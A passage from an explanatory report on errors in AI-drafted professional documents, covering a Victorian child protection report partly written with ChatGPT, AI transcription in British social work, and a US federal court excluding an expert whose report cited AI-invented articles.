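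Some allegations never become formal complaints. In a press release from Senator Padilla's office, Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser Permanente therapist in Northern California, says that AI has already recommended the wrong type of treatment for patients there. Her union co-sponsored the bill, and her statement includes no details of the cases. An outsider would need to know what the software recommended, what the therapist chose instead and how the patient fared to judge them. A therapist who had assessed the patient could have noticed that the recommendation didn't suit them. Therapists at Kaiser apparently did notice, though perhaps only after the recommendation had affected someone's care.

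### A child protection report in Victoria

The best-documented failure involved an assessment of risk to a child in Australia. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) describes a report written for the Children's Court, which needed it to decide whether a young child required protection. The child's parents had been charged in relation to sexual offences, but not offences against the child.

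The worker used ChatGPT to help draft the report. One passage recorded that the father had used a doll for sexual purposes, but a later passage presented the same doll as a strength because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys". The report also referred to "alleged misconduct" and contained American spellings and nonsensical sentences.

The worker said they normally checked ChatGPT's text and changed it where necessary. The team manager reviewed and signed off the report, and the department submitted it to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a legal representative for the department noticed the strange language and the poor risk assessment. The department withdrew and replaced the report. The errors did not change any decision about the child.

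Two people were therefore supposed to have checked the text before it reached the court. Both passages about the doll were in the report, so either person could have caught the worst error by reading it from beginning to end and comparing its description of the parents with the charges. Many errors in psychiatric diagnosis are harder to find because the deciding fact is missing from the document. The case is also a reason for caution about the 96.6% of psychologists who say they review or edit AI content, since this worker said much the same.

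The department then re-examined 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100 of them, or about 13%. This is the closest any of these cases comes to a rate, but it measures suspected use rather than errors. The reviewers looked for clues such as overly positive language, and sometimes disagreed about whether ChatGPT or ordinary poor practice explained them. They had chosen the unit because something had already gone wrong there. They found no other case in which the suspected use had the same potential effect on the assessment of risk.

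The department knew very little about how its staff used AI. Its logs showed that nearly 900 of about 7,000 employees had opened the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. When it emailed them to ask what they used such tools for, ten replied.

The regulator held the department responsible because it had given staff no clear rules or training on these tools. It concluded that more guidance would not be enough, and ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff until 5 November 2026. Where a missed error could leave a child in danger, the regulator preferred that workers not use the tools at all, rather than rely on professional review.

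### Unclear responsibility, and a case in federal court

British councils have since brought AI transcription into social work. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, interviewed 39 social workers across 17 councils. Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, reports that views varied widely on how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for oversight. If a social worker and a manager each assume the other checks the record, an error can get past both, as it did in Victoria. Interviews with 39 people can't show how many councils have this confusion over responsibility. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* adds that social workers may face "professional or legal repercussions" for mistakes in AI-written case notes.

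Courts have started to penalise unchecked AI text in expert evidence. On 18 August 2026 a federal court in Tacoma, Washington, excluded an expert whose report cited academic articles that AI had made up, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026). The same court had sanctioned the plaintiff's lawyer in July over dozens of inaccurate citations in at least five filings.

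The case matters to psychologists and psychiatrists because they often write expert reports for courts. Anyone who had looked up the articles would have found the problem within minutes. Invented citations are unusually easy to prove, which may be one reason such cases reach the public record. Looking up the citations might not reveal a mistaken diagnosis in an expert report, because every article cited could be real.
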